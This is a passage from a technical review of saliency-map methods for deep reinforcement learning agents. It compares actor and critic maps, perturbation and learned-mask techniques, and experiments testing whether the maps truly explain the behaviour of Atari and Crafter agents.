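A simpler way to isolate an action is to skip the softmax and measure how much a perturbation changes the action's advantage. According to Saulières, Yan used this approach in 2023, blurring the image around a pixel and scoring the result with the advantage function. Like a difference between two Q-values, the change in advantage is unaffected by anything that shifts every action's Q-value equally. The result depends on what the agent uses as the state value V. For a greedy agent, V is the highest Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage starts at zero and stays there unless the blur makes another action better. A strict advantage map of a greedy agent would therefore be blank except where a blur changes the decision.

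Subtracting the plain average of the Q-values, as a dueling network does, avoids this. In the driving example, removing the car ahead then lowers the advantage of left by 0.67, and removing the barrier lowers it by 0.33. If all the Q-values are ten times larger, both changes are too, and their ratio is still 2 to 1. The map's pattern therefore does not depend on the scale of the rewards, which is a clear improvement over SARFA. However, SARFA's softmax gives very bad actions almost no weight, which makes it better than the plain average in that respect.

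### Learning the map

*Why the Agent Made that Decision*, by Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), replaces the fixed scoring formula with a trained network, VisionMask. They object that methods such as SARFA alter one small region at a time and ignore combinations of features. VisionMask takes a game screen and produces a map for each available action, giving every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The agent does not change while VisionMask is trained.

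For each action $i$, the method keeps the pixels that map $i$ marks and replaces the rest with background. It then runs the agent on this partial screen and records the logit $z_{ij}$ of every action $j$. If the agent's actual choice was $a$, training minimises two contrastive losses:

$$L_{\text{pos}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}} \qquad L_{\text{neg}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

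The first loss is low when the agent still chooses $a$ after seeing only what map $a$ marks. The second is low when map $a$ supports that choice better than the other actions' maps do. Another term pushes the agent towards equal probabilities for all actions when it sees only the unmarked pixels. A final term limits the size of the maps, because a map of the whole screen would otherwise keep the first loss low.

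Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask in six environments. They measured how often the agent chose the same action when shown the masked screen. They also measured how its probability of choosing that action changed as they added pixels to a blank screen (insertion) or removed them from the original (deletion), starting with the most salient. The table compares SARFA with VisionMask and with Explainer, an earlier learned mask that treats all the other actions as one group. All figures are percentages.

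| Environment | Method | Same action | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | SARFA | 16.9 | 21.4 | 55.6 |
| | Explainer | 92.2 | 49.0 | 23.6 |
| | VisionMask | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 |
| Enduro | SARFA | 27.9 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| | Explainer | 90.2 | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| | VisionMask | 98.7 | 41.2 | 32.9 |
| Seaquest | SARFA | 44.8 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
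| | Explainer | 95.3 | 30.0 | 13.4 |
| | VisionMask | 99.6 | 34.3 | 6.4 |
| Ms Pacman | SARFA | 42.4 | 15.6 | 18.8 |
| | Explainer | 97.6 | 59.2 | 19.6 |
| | VisionMask | 98.7 | 62.8 | 17.0 |
| VizDoom | SARFA | 76.1 | 17.4 | 16.7 |
| | Explainer | 84.2 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| | VisionMask | 87.8 | 18.1 | 14.2 |
| Highway | SARFA | 97.6 | 25.6 | 20.4 |
| | Explainer | 95.0 | 24.4 | 20.4 |
| | VisionMask | 98.1 | 25.8 | 19.8 |

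The "same action" results favour VisionMask because it is trained directly to succeed on that test, and because SARFA scores were never meant to serve as a mask. Explainer also comes much closer to VisionMask than SARFA does in most environments, so much of the improvement seems to come from learning a mask at all, and a smaller part from contrasting the actions.

In Seaquest and Ms Pacman, SARFA scores nearly as well as VisionMask on deletion but far worse on insertion. Removing the pixels SARFA highlights therefore weakens the agent's choice, but those pixels alone are not enough to produce it, probably because SARFA alters one region at a time.

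The results also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros, using black instead of the game's background worsened VisionMask's insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7 but improved its deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8. VisionMask is trained with a limit on map size, so a compact map isn't evidence that the agent relies on a small part of the screen.

Zuo and colleagues also showed 63 people nine of the agents' decisions with VisionMask maps, and more than 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent. The researchers did not show participants maps from other methods or test whether they could predict what the agent would do.

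The researchers also edited a few screens to check the maps. In a Super Mario Bros frame, the agent moved left and the map marked a Piranha Plant, a hazard that rises out of a pipe. When they removed the plant from the image, the agent jumped right instead.

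## The case that saliency maps only suggest hypotheses

Removing the Piranha Plant tested whether the agent moved left to avoid it, which the saliency map alone could not establish. The map showed that the agent's choice was sensitive to the plant's pixels, and it could be accurate even if the agent moved left for another reason. Critic maps have the same limit. In Breakout, a bright tunnel on the map shows that blurring the tunnel changes V, but it doesn't show that V depends on the tunnel because points will come from it.

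Atrey, Clary and Jensen make this case in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They examined 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient, perturbation, object or attention maps. Eleven of these used maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 claims in total. All 46 claims equated the bright regions with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour.

Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. For one, researchers added a pellet to Ms Pacman beside a path that the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised its route. The other 43 include the best-known claims about critics, such as the claim by Wang and colleagues that the value branch attends to the road in Enduro.

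Some claims could not have been tested as written. One was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is hard to say what result would show that the agent had not made this mistake. Atrey and colleagues add that people learn games by sorting what they see into objects with causes and effects, so people tend to assume that a network does the same.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

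Blurring a patch is also an experiment, but it produces screens that the game never would, so the network's output for them may mean little. Atrey and colleagues instead change the game's state and let the game draw the new screen. They use ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object.

They first rewrite a claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads it to behave in a certain way. For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to steer the ball there. Next, they find a change that leaves the concept intact. A tunnel is still a tunnel if the whole wall moves sideways, so if the claim is true, the saliency should move with it. They recompute the maps after the change and average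 the saliency in a box around each object.

They tested agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, using gradient, perturbation and object maps. They define saliency by changes in the logits, so they tested actor maps. One illustration shows the critic's saliency for a Breakout frame and two mirrored versions of it, but the paper reports no measurements for critic maps.

In Breakout, shifting the bricks to the left weakened the saliency on the tunnel, and shifting them to the right strengthened it. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was, which counts against the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

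A narrower claim could still be true, because an agent that always digs on one side may have learned about tunnels only there. The experiment also compared maps without measuring whether the agent steered the ball towards the moved tunnel. The test would be less suitable for a critic, because a tunnel that is harder to reach is worth less, so even an accurate critic's map might change. A better test for a critic would continue the game from each altered state and compare V with the rewards that follow.

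### The score and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and its displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display by resetting the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency on the score changed over time in almost the same way as before.

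In the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27 depending on the alteration. (The paper describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but by its own p-values all but one are significant.) The maps correctly indicated that the agent's actions depended on the score, since changing the score harmed its play. But they did not show how the agent used the score or how much a particular change would harm its play.

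The other Amidar claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies, because enemies close to the player seemed more salient. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent link between distance and saliency, while the perturbation maps showed a weak one, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. But when Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation was significant for only one of the five, at −0.13. Distance itself therefore had little effect on saliency, even though the two were weakly correlated in the perturbation maps.

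### Randomising the network's weights

The first question about a saliency map is whether it reflects what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing this by replacing the learned weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. A gradient map of a linear model passes because it consists of the weights themselves. Guided backpropagation failed on image classifiers because its maps still resembled the image's edges after the weights were randomized.

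Huber and colleagues applied this test to perturbation maps of Q-networks that play Ms Pacman, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. They compared five methods:

- Occlusion sensitivity covers one square patch at a time and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value.
- Noise sensitivity is the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, which measures the change in the whole list of outputs.
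- SARFA measures the change in the chosen action's softmax share, adjusted for relevance.
- RISE covers random parts of the screen many times and scores each pixel by the outputs of the runs that left it visible.
- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the results.

They randomised one layer after another, starting with the output layer, and compared the maps on 1,000 states per game. Most maps changed considerably. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when only the output layer was random, even though that layer affects the agent's choice most directly. Using black circles instead of a blur made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of all the Q-values, made the maps depend much more on the weights.

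A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the last hidden layer when someone blurs a region, and let $W$ be the weights from that layer to $n$ outputs. If the weights are random, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\big] = \tfrac12\, n\,\sigma^2\,\lVert \Delta h\rVert^2$$

The score therefore mostly reflects how much the region affects the hidden layer, whatever the output weights are. If the weights are normally distributed, the score's standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/n}$ times its average, where $n$ is the number of outputs. That is 33% of the average with 18 actions, but 141% with a single output. By this reasoning, the problem should be worse for the actor's map in an actor-critic agent, which sums over all the logits, than for the critic's map, which uses only V. Huber and colleagues could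 not check this because their agents had no separate critic.

The test can only rule out methods, because a map may depend on the learned weights and still lead people to the wrong explanation. Its results also depend on how researchers randomise the weights, as *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) points out.

### Uncovering the most salient pixels first

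Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test, like the one in the VisionMask study. They uncovered a hidden screen 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the total, and after each step recorded the network's output for the action it originally chose. They scored each map by the area under the resulting curve.

Because a Q-value combines the state's value with the action's advantage, an insertion test on it can give a map a high score for highlighting features that affect only the value, not the choice. The table illustrates this with the earlier driving example. It lists the average output over the five stages from a fully hidden to a fully visible scene, with the advantage measured against the unweighted average of the three Q-values.

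| Order of uncovering | Average Q(left) | Average advantage of left |
|---|---|---|
| Score, car ahead, barrier, distant car | 12.6 | 0.37 |
| Car ahead, barrier, score, distant car | 11.6 | 0.57 |
| Score, distant car, car ahead, barrier | 11.6 | 0.17 |

Uncovering the score first gives the best result for the Q-value, although the score is irrelevant to the choice to go left. Uncovering the car ahead and the barrier first gives the best result for the advantage.

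The last row follows the order of the perturbation map of Q(left), which correctly ranks the features by the size of their effect. It still does worse on the Q-value than the first row, because the distant car lowers the value and the test penalises uncovering it early. This is a serious problem for testing critic maps, since a critic must also account for dangers. It may also partly explain the blur method's poor results below, because that method discards the sign of each change, while occlusion sensitivity keeps it.

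Huber and colleagues therefore ran the test separately for the Q-value and the advantage. They also hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. These are the average results with black, where higher is better:

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Best LIME version | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
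| Ms Pacman, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

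SARFA ranked first for the advantage in every game except Breakout, while occlusion sensitivity or LIME ranked first for the Q-value. A greedy agent's highest Q-value is also its state value, so the Q-value results are the closest these tests come to evaluating critic maps. The two sets of rankings show that a method can be good at finding what affects the value but poor at finding what affects the choice, or the reverse.

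The ranking changed when random noise hid the pixels. RISE then did best on the Q-value in three games, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders a random map beat all five methods on the advantage. Much of this depended on whether the map and the test used similar perturbations. In Frostbite, switching occlusion sensitivity from black to grey squares raised its Q-value result in the test with noise from 0.56 to 3.54, but lowered its result in the test with black from 5.65 to 0.50, no better than a random map. Huber and colleagues had also tuned each method's settings on the insertion test itself, so the figures probably overstate the methods' performance somewhat.

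*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that what replaces the hidden pixels strongly affects how methods rank on insertion and deletion tests. Zuo and colleagues' results fit this. In Ms Pacman, they measured an insertion score of 45.7% for RISE and 15.6% for SARFA, whereas in the table above, SARFA did far better than RISE on the advantage. But they also used a different agent and measured action probabilities, so the replacement pixels may not be the only reason for the difference.

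### Replies to the sceptics

Gajcin and Dusparic cite the hint-pixel test as a case of saliency maps uncovering overfitting. The test meets the sceptics' standard because Greydanus and colleagues had planted the shortcut and knew what the maps should show. The result is harder to extend to maps of ordinary agents, where no one knows the right answer in advance.

Rosynski and colleagues dispute that guided backpropagation acts only as an edge detector in reinforcement learning. They argue that its maps differ between well and badly trained networks and helped them find programming errors, including some in a value branch. This suggests that the maps depend on what the network has learned. But Rosynski and colleagues don't report randomising the weights layer by layer, which is the test the method failed in image classification, so they haven't shown that it passes in reinforcement learning.

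Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues chose and checked their hypotheses by inspecting maps by hand. Automatic tests avoid this problem, but they cannot show whether an agent is aiming at a tunnel. A convincing explanation therefore needs to pass both automatic tests and tests of specific hypotheses like this one.

Other experiments support the sceptics. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) tested agents that control robot arms by adding irrelevant objects to the scene. One agent's map highlighted such an object strongly and another's hardly at all, yet the object reduced both agents' performance equally, by more than 70%. Someone who trusted the maps would have expected the second agent to be much more robust.

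### Newer tests, including one of a critic

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues add up the saliency on each object and check the totals against behaviour. In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for two types of Q-network, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-networks lost nearly all their reward, while the other agents were hardly affected. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

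They also trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls. When an agent could reach only one ball at a time, it mostly went for the one with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. The main patterns in both games also appeared with three other saliency methods.

These are the kind of experiments Atrey and colleagues called for, but they do not separate the actor from the critic. The saliency totals come from a hidden layer that the two share in A2C and PPO. The recolouring test also can't show whether the critic is robust, since a trained agent doesn't use the critic's value estimates to choose actions.

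Zuo and colleagues also removed objects other than the Piranha Plant. When they removed a car ahead in Enduro, the agent accelerated, and when they removed a shark in Seaquest, the agent stopped firing. These edits confirm that the objects affected the action in those frames. The Seaquest map also highlighted the oxygen bar, but Zuo and colleagues report no edit that tests whether the bar affected the action.

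Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) test a critic directly in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They note that earlier experiments of this kind focused mainly on the policy. Their PPO agent plays Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft, and earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. They change one or two things in a state and check whether the critic's value estimate, V, responds as the game's rules imply. For example, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, so V should be highest when both are present.

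| Expected effect on V | How often the critic matched it |
|---|---|
| Highest with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe, out of the four combinations | 95.6% |
| Highest with both iron and a stone pickaxe, out of the four combinations | 87.7% |
| Higher with a ripe plant than with an unripe one | 99.3% |
| Nearby water adds most when the agent's health and water are both low | 82.3% |
| Lower with a late-game inventory than with an early one, in both early and late scenes | 89.1% |

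Random values would match the diamond and iron predictions 25% of the time and the plant prediction 50% of the time, so these are strong results. For the diamond prediction, Naderi and colleagues left out states in which the agent already had the materials for an iron pickaxe, because it could then make one.

A saliency map of a single frame might mark the diamond, but it could not have shown that the diamond raises V mainly when the agent has the right tool. However, the study includes no saliency maps, and its agent receives a symbolic description of the scene instead of pixels. Critic maps for the same states would show whether the diamond becomes more salient once the pickaxe is in the inventory.

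## Are critic maps more spread out, or does the measurement make them look so?

Anyone who has both critic and actor maps can measure whether the critic maps are more diffuse. This takes no intervention, unlike finding out what a bright region means. Most people who have compared the two did it by eye, though, and several routine steps in making a map change how spread out it looks.

Suppose three regions of a screen score 4, 2 and 1 in the critic's map and 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001 in the actor's. If a researcher colours every region that scores above 0.5, the critic's map has three bright regions and the actor's is blank. Dividing each map by its own total makes the two identical, with 57%, 29% and 14% of the saliency in the three regions.

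### Different units, and a softmax that hardly moves

Large differences in scale between critic and actor maps are normal because the outputs have different units. V is in units of reward, so multiplying every reward in a game by 10 multiplies the critic's gradients by 10 and its squared perturbation scores by 100, even though the best policy stays the same. Logits don't depend on the units of reward in this way, and probabilities can only range from 0 to 1.

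Researchers also disagree about which of the actor's outputs to use. Greydanus and colleagues measure changes in the logits. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues apply the same blur but measure changes in the softmax probabilities.

This matters most when the agent is confident. With two actions whose logits differ by $d = z_a - z_b$, the gradient of the first action's probability is

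$$\nabla \pi(a|s) = \pi(a|s)\,\big(1 - \pi(a|s)\big)\,\nabla d$$

The factor in front of $\nabla d$ is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and 0.001 when it is 99.9% certain, so the gradient is 250 times smaller even if the pixels affect the logits as much as before. Taking the logarithm of the probability does not help, because the factor is then $1 - \pi(a|s)$, which also approaches zero.

Perturbation scores shrink in the same way. In this example, blurring a region always lowers the preferred action's logit by 2:

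| Logit gap, before and after | Probability of the preferred action | Score from logits | Score from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → −1 | 73% → 27% | 2 | 0.21 |
| 3 → 1 | 95% → 73% | 2 | 0.05 |
| 7 → 5 | 99.9% → 99.3% | 2 | 0.00003 |

The score computed from probabilities is more than 6,000 times higher in the first row than in the last. V isn't capped at 1 as a probability is, so a confident agent's probability map can look blank beside its critic's map. The blank map is accurate, because blurring one region does little to change a confident agent's choice, but it isn't evidence that the actor depends on a smaller part of the screen than the critic does.

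### Actor gradients multiplied by 250

Rosynski and colleagues encountered this problem of scale. They trained a dueling Q-network, a recurrent dueling network with attention, and A3C agents with and without an LSTM. All four played Seaquest, and the dueling Q-network and the plain A3C agent also played Breakout.

For the A3C agent in Breakout, the critic's gradient map showed some arbitrary-looking patches around the ball. The actor's map showed nothing until Rosynski and colleagues multiplied its gradients by 250. They describe mapping the network's two outputs, and if the actor's output was its probabilities, a saturated softmax is a likely cause. (It is a coincidence that the two-action example above also gives a factor of 250.)

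The actor's Grad-CAM maps did not need this boost. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of a convolutional layer by its average gradient, so making all the gradients 250 times smaller does not change a heat map that is rescaled to its own maximum. In Breakout, the Grad-CAM maps of the actor and the critic both picked out the ball and the paddle, but the actor's map was inverted, with the objects dark against a brighter background. An inverted map would score as very diffuse on a measure of spread, even though it outlines the same two objects.

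The critic's maps weren't always diffuse. In Seaquest, the A3C agent stayed at one depth and shot left and right, and its critic's gradient map strongly marked the fish at that depth and almost nothing elsewhere.

A messy value map can be a sign of a bug, as happened in the same study. While Rosynski and colleagues were developing the attention agent, it scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as many as a similar network, so the score alone would not have revealed a problem. But guided backpropagation showed that only the advantage branch had learned anything, while the value branch's gradients were strong but chaotic. The team traced the problem to two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the branches merged. Someone who expected value maps to cover the whole screen might have accepted the chaotic map as normal.

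### What rescaling fixes

Researchers usually rescale maps before displaying them, often by hand. In the notebook that compares gradient and blur maps of a Breakout frame, Greydanus and colleagues multiply each map by a number labeled in the code as a fudge factor. For the gradient maps, the factors are 1 for the actor and 15 for the critic. For the blur maps, they are 200 for the actor and 100 for the critic.

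Such factors make both colours visible, but they can also change a map's apparent width, because a screen has a maximum brightness. Suppose a map has a peak at full brightness, surrounded by a halo a tenth as bright. Multiplying the map by 15 brings the halo to full brightness too, so the compact spot looks broad.

Rescaling each frame to its own maximum avoids hand-picked factors but hides how strongly the output depends on the screen. In Enduro, the nearly blank advantage map of the empty road would become as bright as the map with a car just ahead. When Rosynski and colleagues scaled each frame separately, the maps flashed from frame to frame. Scaling a whole video at once gave smoother maps, in which weak gradients stayed weak, and they found this better for comparing the value and advantage branches.

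Dividing each map by its total works well for measuring spread because it removes any constant factor, whether from the units, the softmax or the display. It does not remove effects that change some regions more than others.

### What rescaling leaves in place

Squaring saliency scores makes a map look more concentrated. In a map with one region at 3 and nine regions at 1, the top region has 25% of the saliency. Squaring the scores raises its share to 50% and lowers the effective number of regions, $e^H$, where $H$ is the map's entropy, from 9.1 to 6. Greydanus and colleagues square both of their maps, so this does not favour the actor or the critic, but it makes their maps look more concentrated than unsquared gradient maps, such as those of Wang and colleagues.

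Using logits adds another distortion. If $\Delta z_a$ is the change in the logit of action $a$ when someone blurs a region, and $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average change over all $n$ actions, then

$$\sum_a \Delta z_a^2 = n\,\overline{\Delta z}^{\,2} + \sum_a \big(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z}\big)^2$$

The first term comes from a shift that all the logits share, which has no effect on the policy. Suppose blurring part of the background lowers all four of a Breakout agent's logits by 1, while blurring the ball raises "left" by 1 and lowers "right" by 1. The background scores 2 and the ball scores 1, although only blurring the ball changes the policy. Subtracting the average change before squaring removes the shared shift, and so does measuring changes in probabilities instead of logits.

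Adding the same constant to every logit on every frame would not affect a blur map, because the constant cancels when the method compares the two runs. But it would change the notebook's gradient map, because the code weights each logit's gradient by the logit itself. Two agents with identical policies could therefore have different actor maps.

The number of outputs also affects how spread out a map is, because summing the squared changes in several logits evens out the actor's map. Suppose again that the output weights are random and normally distributed, and that blurring any region changes the hidden layer by the same amount but in an unrelated direction. The effective number of regions, as a share of all regions, is then about 48% for a map of one output, 79% for four logits and 95% for 18. In this idealised case, summing over logits makes the actor's map more spread out than the critic's,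 which is the opposite of the common impression.

Probabilities can distort the pattern in the other direction. Suppose one region narrows a logit gap of 7 by 2 and another closes it completely, again by lowering only the preferred logit. The second region scores 12 times as high as the first in a logit map, but about 7,500 times as high in a probability map. The probability map therefore shows little besides regions that could change the decision by themselves. But Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities, so this effect evidently didn't dominate in their agents.

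The maps of Greydanus and colleagues and those of Mott and colleagues can't be pooled to decide whether critic maps are more spread out than actor maps, because they come from different agents and were computed for different actor outputs.

### Measured maps of an actor and a critic

Trumpp and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They had PPO agents play Starpilot at different screen resolutions and took the gradients of V and of the log-probability of an action. For each frame, they divided the absolute gradients by their 99th percentile, capped the result at 1 and marked every pixel above 0.1. They defined sparsity as the share of unmarked pixels, averaged over all frames of five episodes.

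This removes most of the problems above. Both outputs are single numbers, both maps come from the same network, and each map has its own scale. A nearly certain policy still has tiny gradients, but rescaling the map compensates for their size. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the log-probability.

The critic's masks were broad, and their sparsity, the share of the screen left unmarked, hardly changed with resolution. For the actor, the effect of resolution depended on the architecture. Trumpp and colleagues compared two networks with the same convolutional layers. Impala passes on the features from each position separately, while Impoola first averages them over the whole image. With Impoola, the actor's sparsity rose from about 0.72 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.82 at 112 by 112. With Impala, it stayed about the same on unseen levels, and the actor's masks remained diffuse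 even at high resolution.

The clearest contrast between a broad critic map and a focused actor map therefore appears only with Impoola, in one game. The agents' actor and critic also share an encoder, and Trumpp and colleagues give the critic's sparsity only in a graph. The sparsity figures also depend on the threshold. Squaring the gradients before applying the threshold would be equivalent to raising it from 0.1 to 0.32, which would make every map sparser. A map of pure Gaussian noise would have a sparsity of about 0.20 by their measure.

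Still, units and display settings can't explain this result. The critic's maps may be broad because the agents trained on 200 levels with varied backgrounds, and a critic can use the background to recognise a level and recall how much reward it offers, as in Ninja. If so, the critic's masks should be narrower in agents trained on unlimited levels. Trumpp and colleagues also trained such agents, but they report masks only for the agents trained on restricted levels.

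### Studies that measure maps without comparing the two

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* has the most detailed measurements of saliency during training. Beylier, Selder and colleagues recorded each object's share of the saliency on the same 50 screens throughout training, so any change had to come from the network. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes an output's score back through the network one layer at a time while keeping the total constant.

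In Breakout, agents trained with each of the four algorithms shifted saliency from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle before their play noticeably improved. The Q-networks only later came to put much more saliency on the bricks than A2C and PPO did. Because Q-values estimate return, this difference might look like evidence that value maps cover more of the screen.

However, much of the gap seems to come from the training data. Q-networks learn from a buffer of stored experience, and the share of saliency on the bricks ranged from about 25% to 60% as Beylier and colleagues increased the buffer's size. With small buffers, the share was close to that in A2C and PPO. Buffer size appeared to matter less for QR-DQN, one of the two types of Q-network. The study can't compare actor and critic maps, because the actor and critic share the measured layer.

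How spread out a map looks depends on the saliency method. For 50 agents in each of three versions of Pong, gradient maps, smoothed gradient maps and blur maps all put more than 60% of their saliency on the background. Relevance propagation put more on the objects than any of the other three. The agents were the same, so the difference came entirely from the method.

Beylier and colleagues know of only two earlier studies that measured saliency patterns systematically. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) tracked the objects that mattered to Q-networks in Breakout, and Guo and colleagues (2021) compared the maps of PPO agents with where people look. As Beylier and colleagues describe them, neither study compares an actor with a critic. Huber and colleagues also measure maps instead of inspecting them, but they measure how faithful the maps are, not how spread out, and their Q-networks have no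 actor.

A map's measured spread can differ from how spread out it looks. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025), a small student project, compares the Grad-CAM maps of five agents in the platform game CoinRun. Pandev calls the Q-network's maps diffuse, yet they had the lowest coverage of the five, at 28.1%. The maps Pandev considers the most structured, from a curiosity-driven agent, had the highest, at 37.6%. This project doesn't compare actor and critic maps either.

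Some critic maps are clearly compact, so a critic evidently doesn't need to depend on the whole screen to assess the whole state. Mott and colleagues tested an ordinary agent on Ms Pacman, and its critic responded mostly to the score display. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, reports a CoinRun example in which ten position-channel pairs, each a single feature at one place, accounted for over 80% of a critic's attribution.

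### A test that would settle the question

A fair test would compute both maps for the same agent, on the same frames and with the same perturbations. It would reduce the actor's output to one number, such as the difference between its two highest logits, so that common shifts cancel and neither map adds up several outputs. It would then divide each map by its total and calculate the effective share of the screen:

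$$E = \frac{e^{H}}{N}$$

Here $H$ is again the map's entropy, and $N$ is the number of locations. $E$ is 1 for a perfectly even map and $1/N$ for a map with a single bright location. Unlike sparsity, $E$ needs no threshold. Calculating $E$ for each frame before averaging would keep a few frames with very large gradients from dominating the result.

The test should compare agents with shared and separate networks on the same fixed set of frames. If the critic's maps were wider than the actor's only when the networks were separate, specialised features would be the likely cause. If they were no wider in either case, the way people display the maps probably made critics look diffuse. Training each design several times would show whether the difference exceeds ordinary variation between runs, and using at least two saliency methods would show whether it depends on the method.

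A useful control would be to replace the final layer's weights with random ones and measure $E$ again. Any remaining difference between actor and critic maps would come from the measurement, because random weights contain nothing the agent has learned about choosing actions or predicting return.

No published study appears to do all of this. The comparison by Trumpp and colleagues lacks separate networks, a second game and a measure that does not depend on a threshold. The part of the test that uses shared networks would take little computation, since Greydanus and colleagues have released trained agents for Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. Testing 1,000 frames from each game with their grid of 256 blurs per frame would take fewer than 800,000 runs of a small network.

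## Do critic maps look ahead, or read the score and other correlates of return?

A compact critic map doesn't necessarily mark anything that will happen later. In the Enduro frames of Wang and colleagues, the value map marked the displayed score and the horizon, and some later critic maps marked little except the score. The score can help a critic because, in many games, the points collected so far are a good predictor of how many remain. The dispute is whether critic maps mark the sources of later reward or things that merely tend to accompany it.

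### Two Ms Pacman agents

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* gives the clearest contrast. Mott and colleagues ran the blur test on two trained agents after more than 200 frames of Ms Pacman. Both agents' policy maps stayed close to the player. The ordinary agent's value map mostly covered the score, while the attention agent's followed several longer paths the player might take through the maze.

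The attention agent's image network turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. A memory layer then produces four queries, each of which gives every location a weight and adds up the weighted features into one short vector. The agent computes its policy and its value estimate V from these four vectors and a few other inputs, so it can use only some of the information on the screen. One query traced paths ahead of the player, and its weights matched the value map. The ordinary agent has no such bottleneck, because a deep network computes its policy and V directly from the screen.

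The two agents differ in more than attention, so comparing them doesn't show that attention makes a critic look ahead. The attention agent has a memory and receives its previous reward as an input, so it could keep track of its points without the display. If it does, blurring the score in the last frame would have little effect. The ordinary agent has no memory and must find any sign of progress in its current input.

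The agents also play at different levels. The attention agent scored 443% in Ms Pacman and the ordinary agent 196%, where 100% is human performance, so their critics were predicting the results of different policies. Mott and colleagues also trained an agent with memory but no attention, which would be a natural control, but it scored only 6% in this game.

Critics in agents with attention can use the score too. Mott and colleagues report that their attention agents commonly attend to the score, which they call important for calculating the value. In Enduro, one query scanned the horizon for cars while another mostly followed the player's car and the score. The network's design probably affects which clues a critic uses, but the Ms Pacman comparison can't show which part of the design is responsible.

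### Why the score can replace a forecast

Consider an invented maze with 100 pellets worth one point each, and an agent that always collects them all. Without discounting, V is the number of pellets left, $p$. The score is $k = 100 - p$. A critic could count the pellets, subtract the score from 100, or combine the two with any weight $w$:

$$V = w\,(100 - k) + (1 - w)\,p$$

Every choice of $w$ gives the correct value on every screen the game can produce, but the saliency map depends on $w$. With $w = 0$ the map marks only the pellets, and with $w = 1$ it marks only the score. With $w = 1.5$ it marks both, but the pellets have the wrong sign, because painting an extra pellet onto the screen would lower V by 0.5.

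A critic that reads the score and one that reads the pellets would fit the training data equally well, because the score and the pellets never change independently. The network learns whichever is easier, and a few digits in a fixed place may be easier to learn than dots scattered across a maze.

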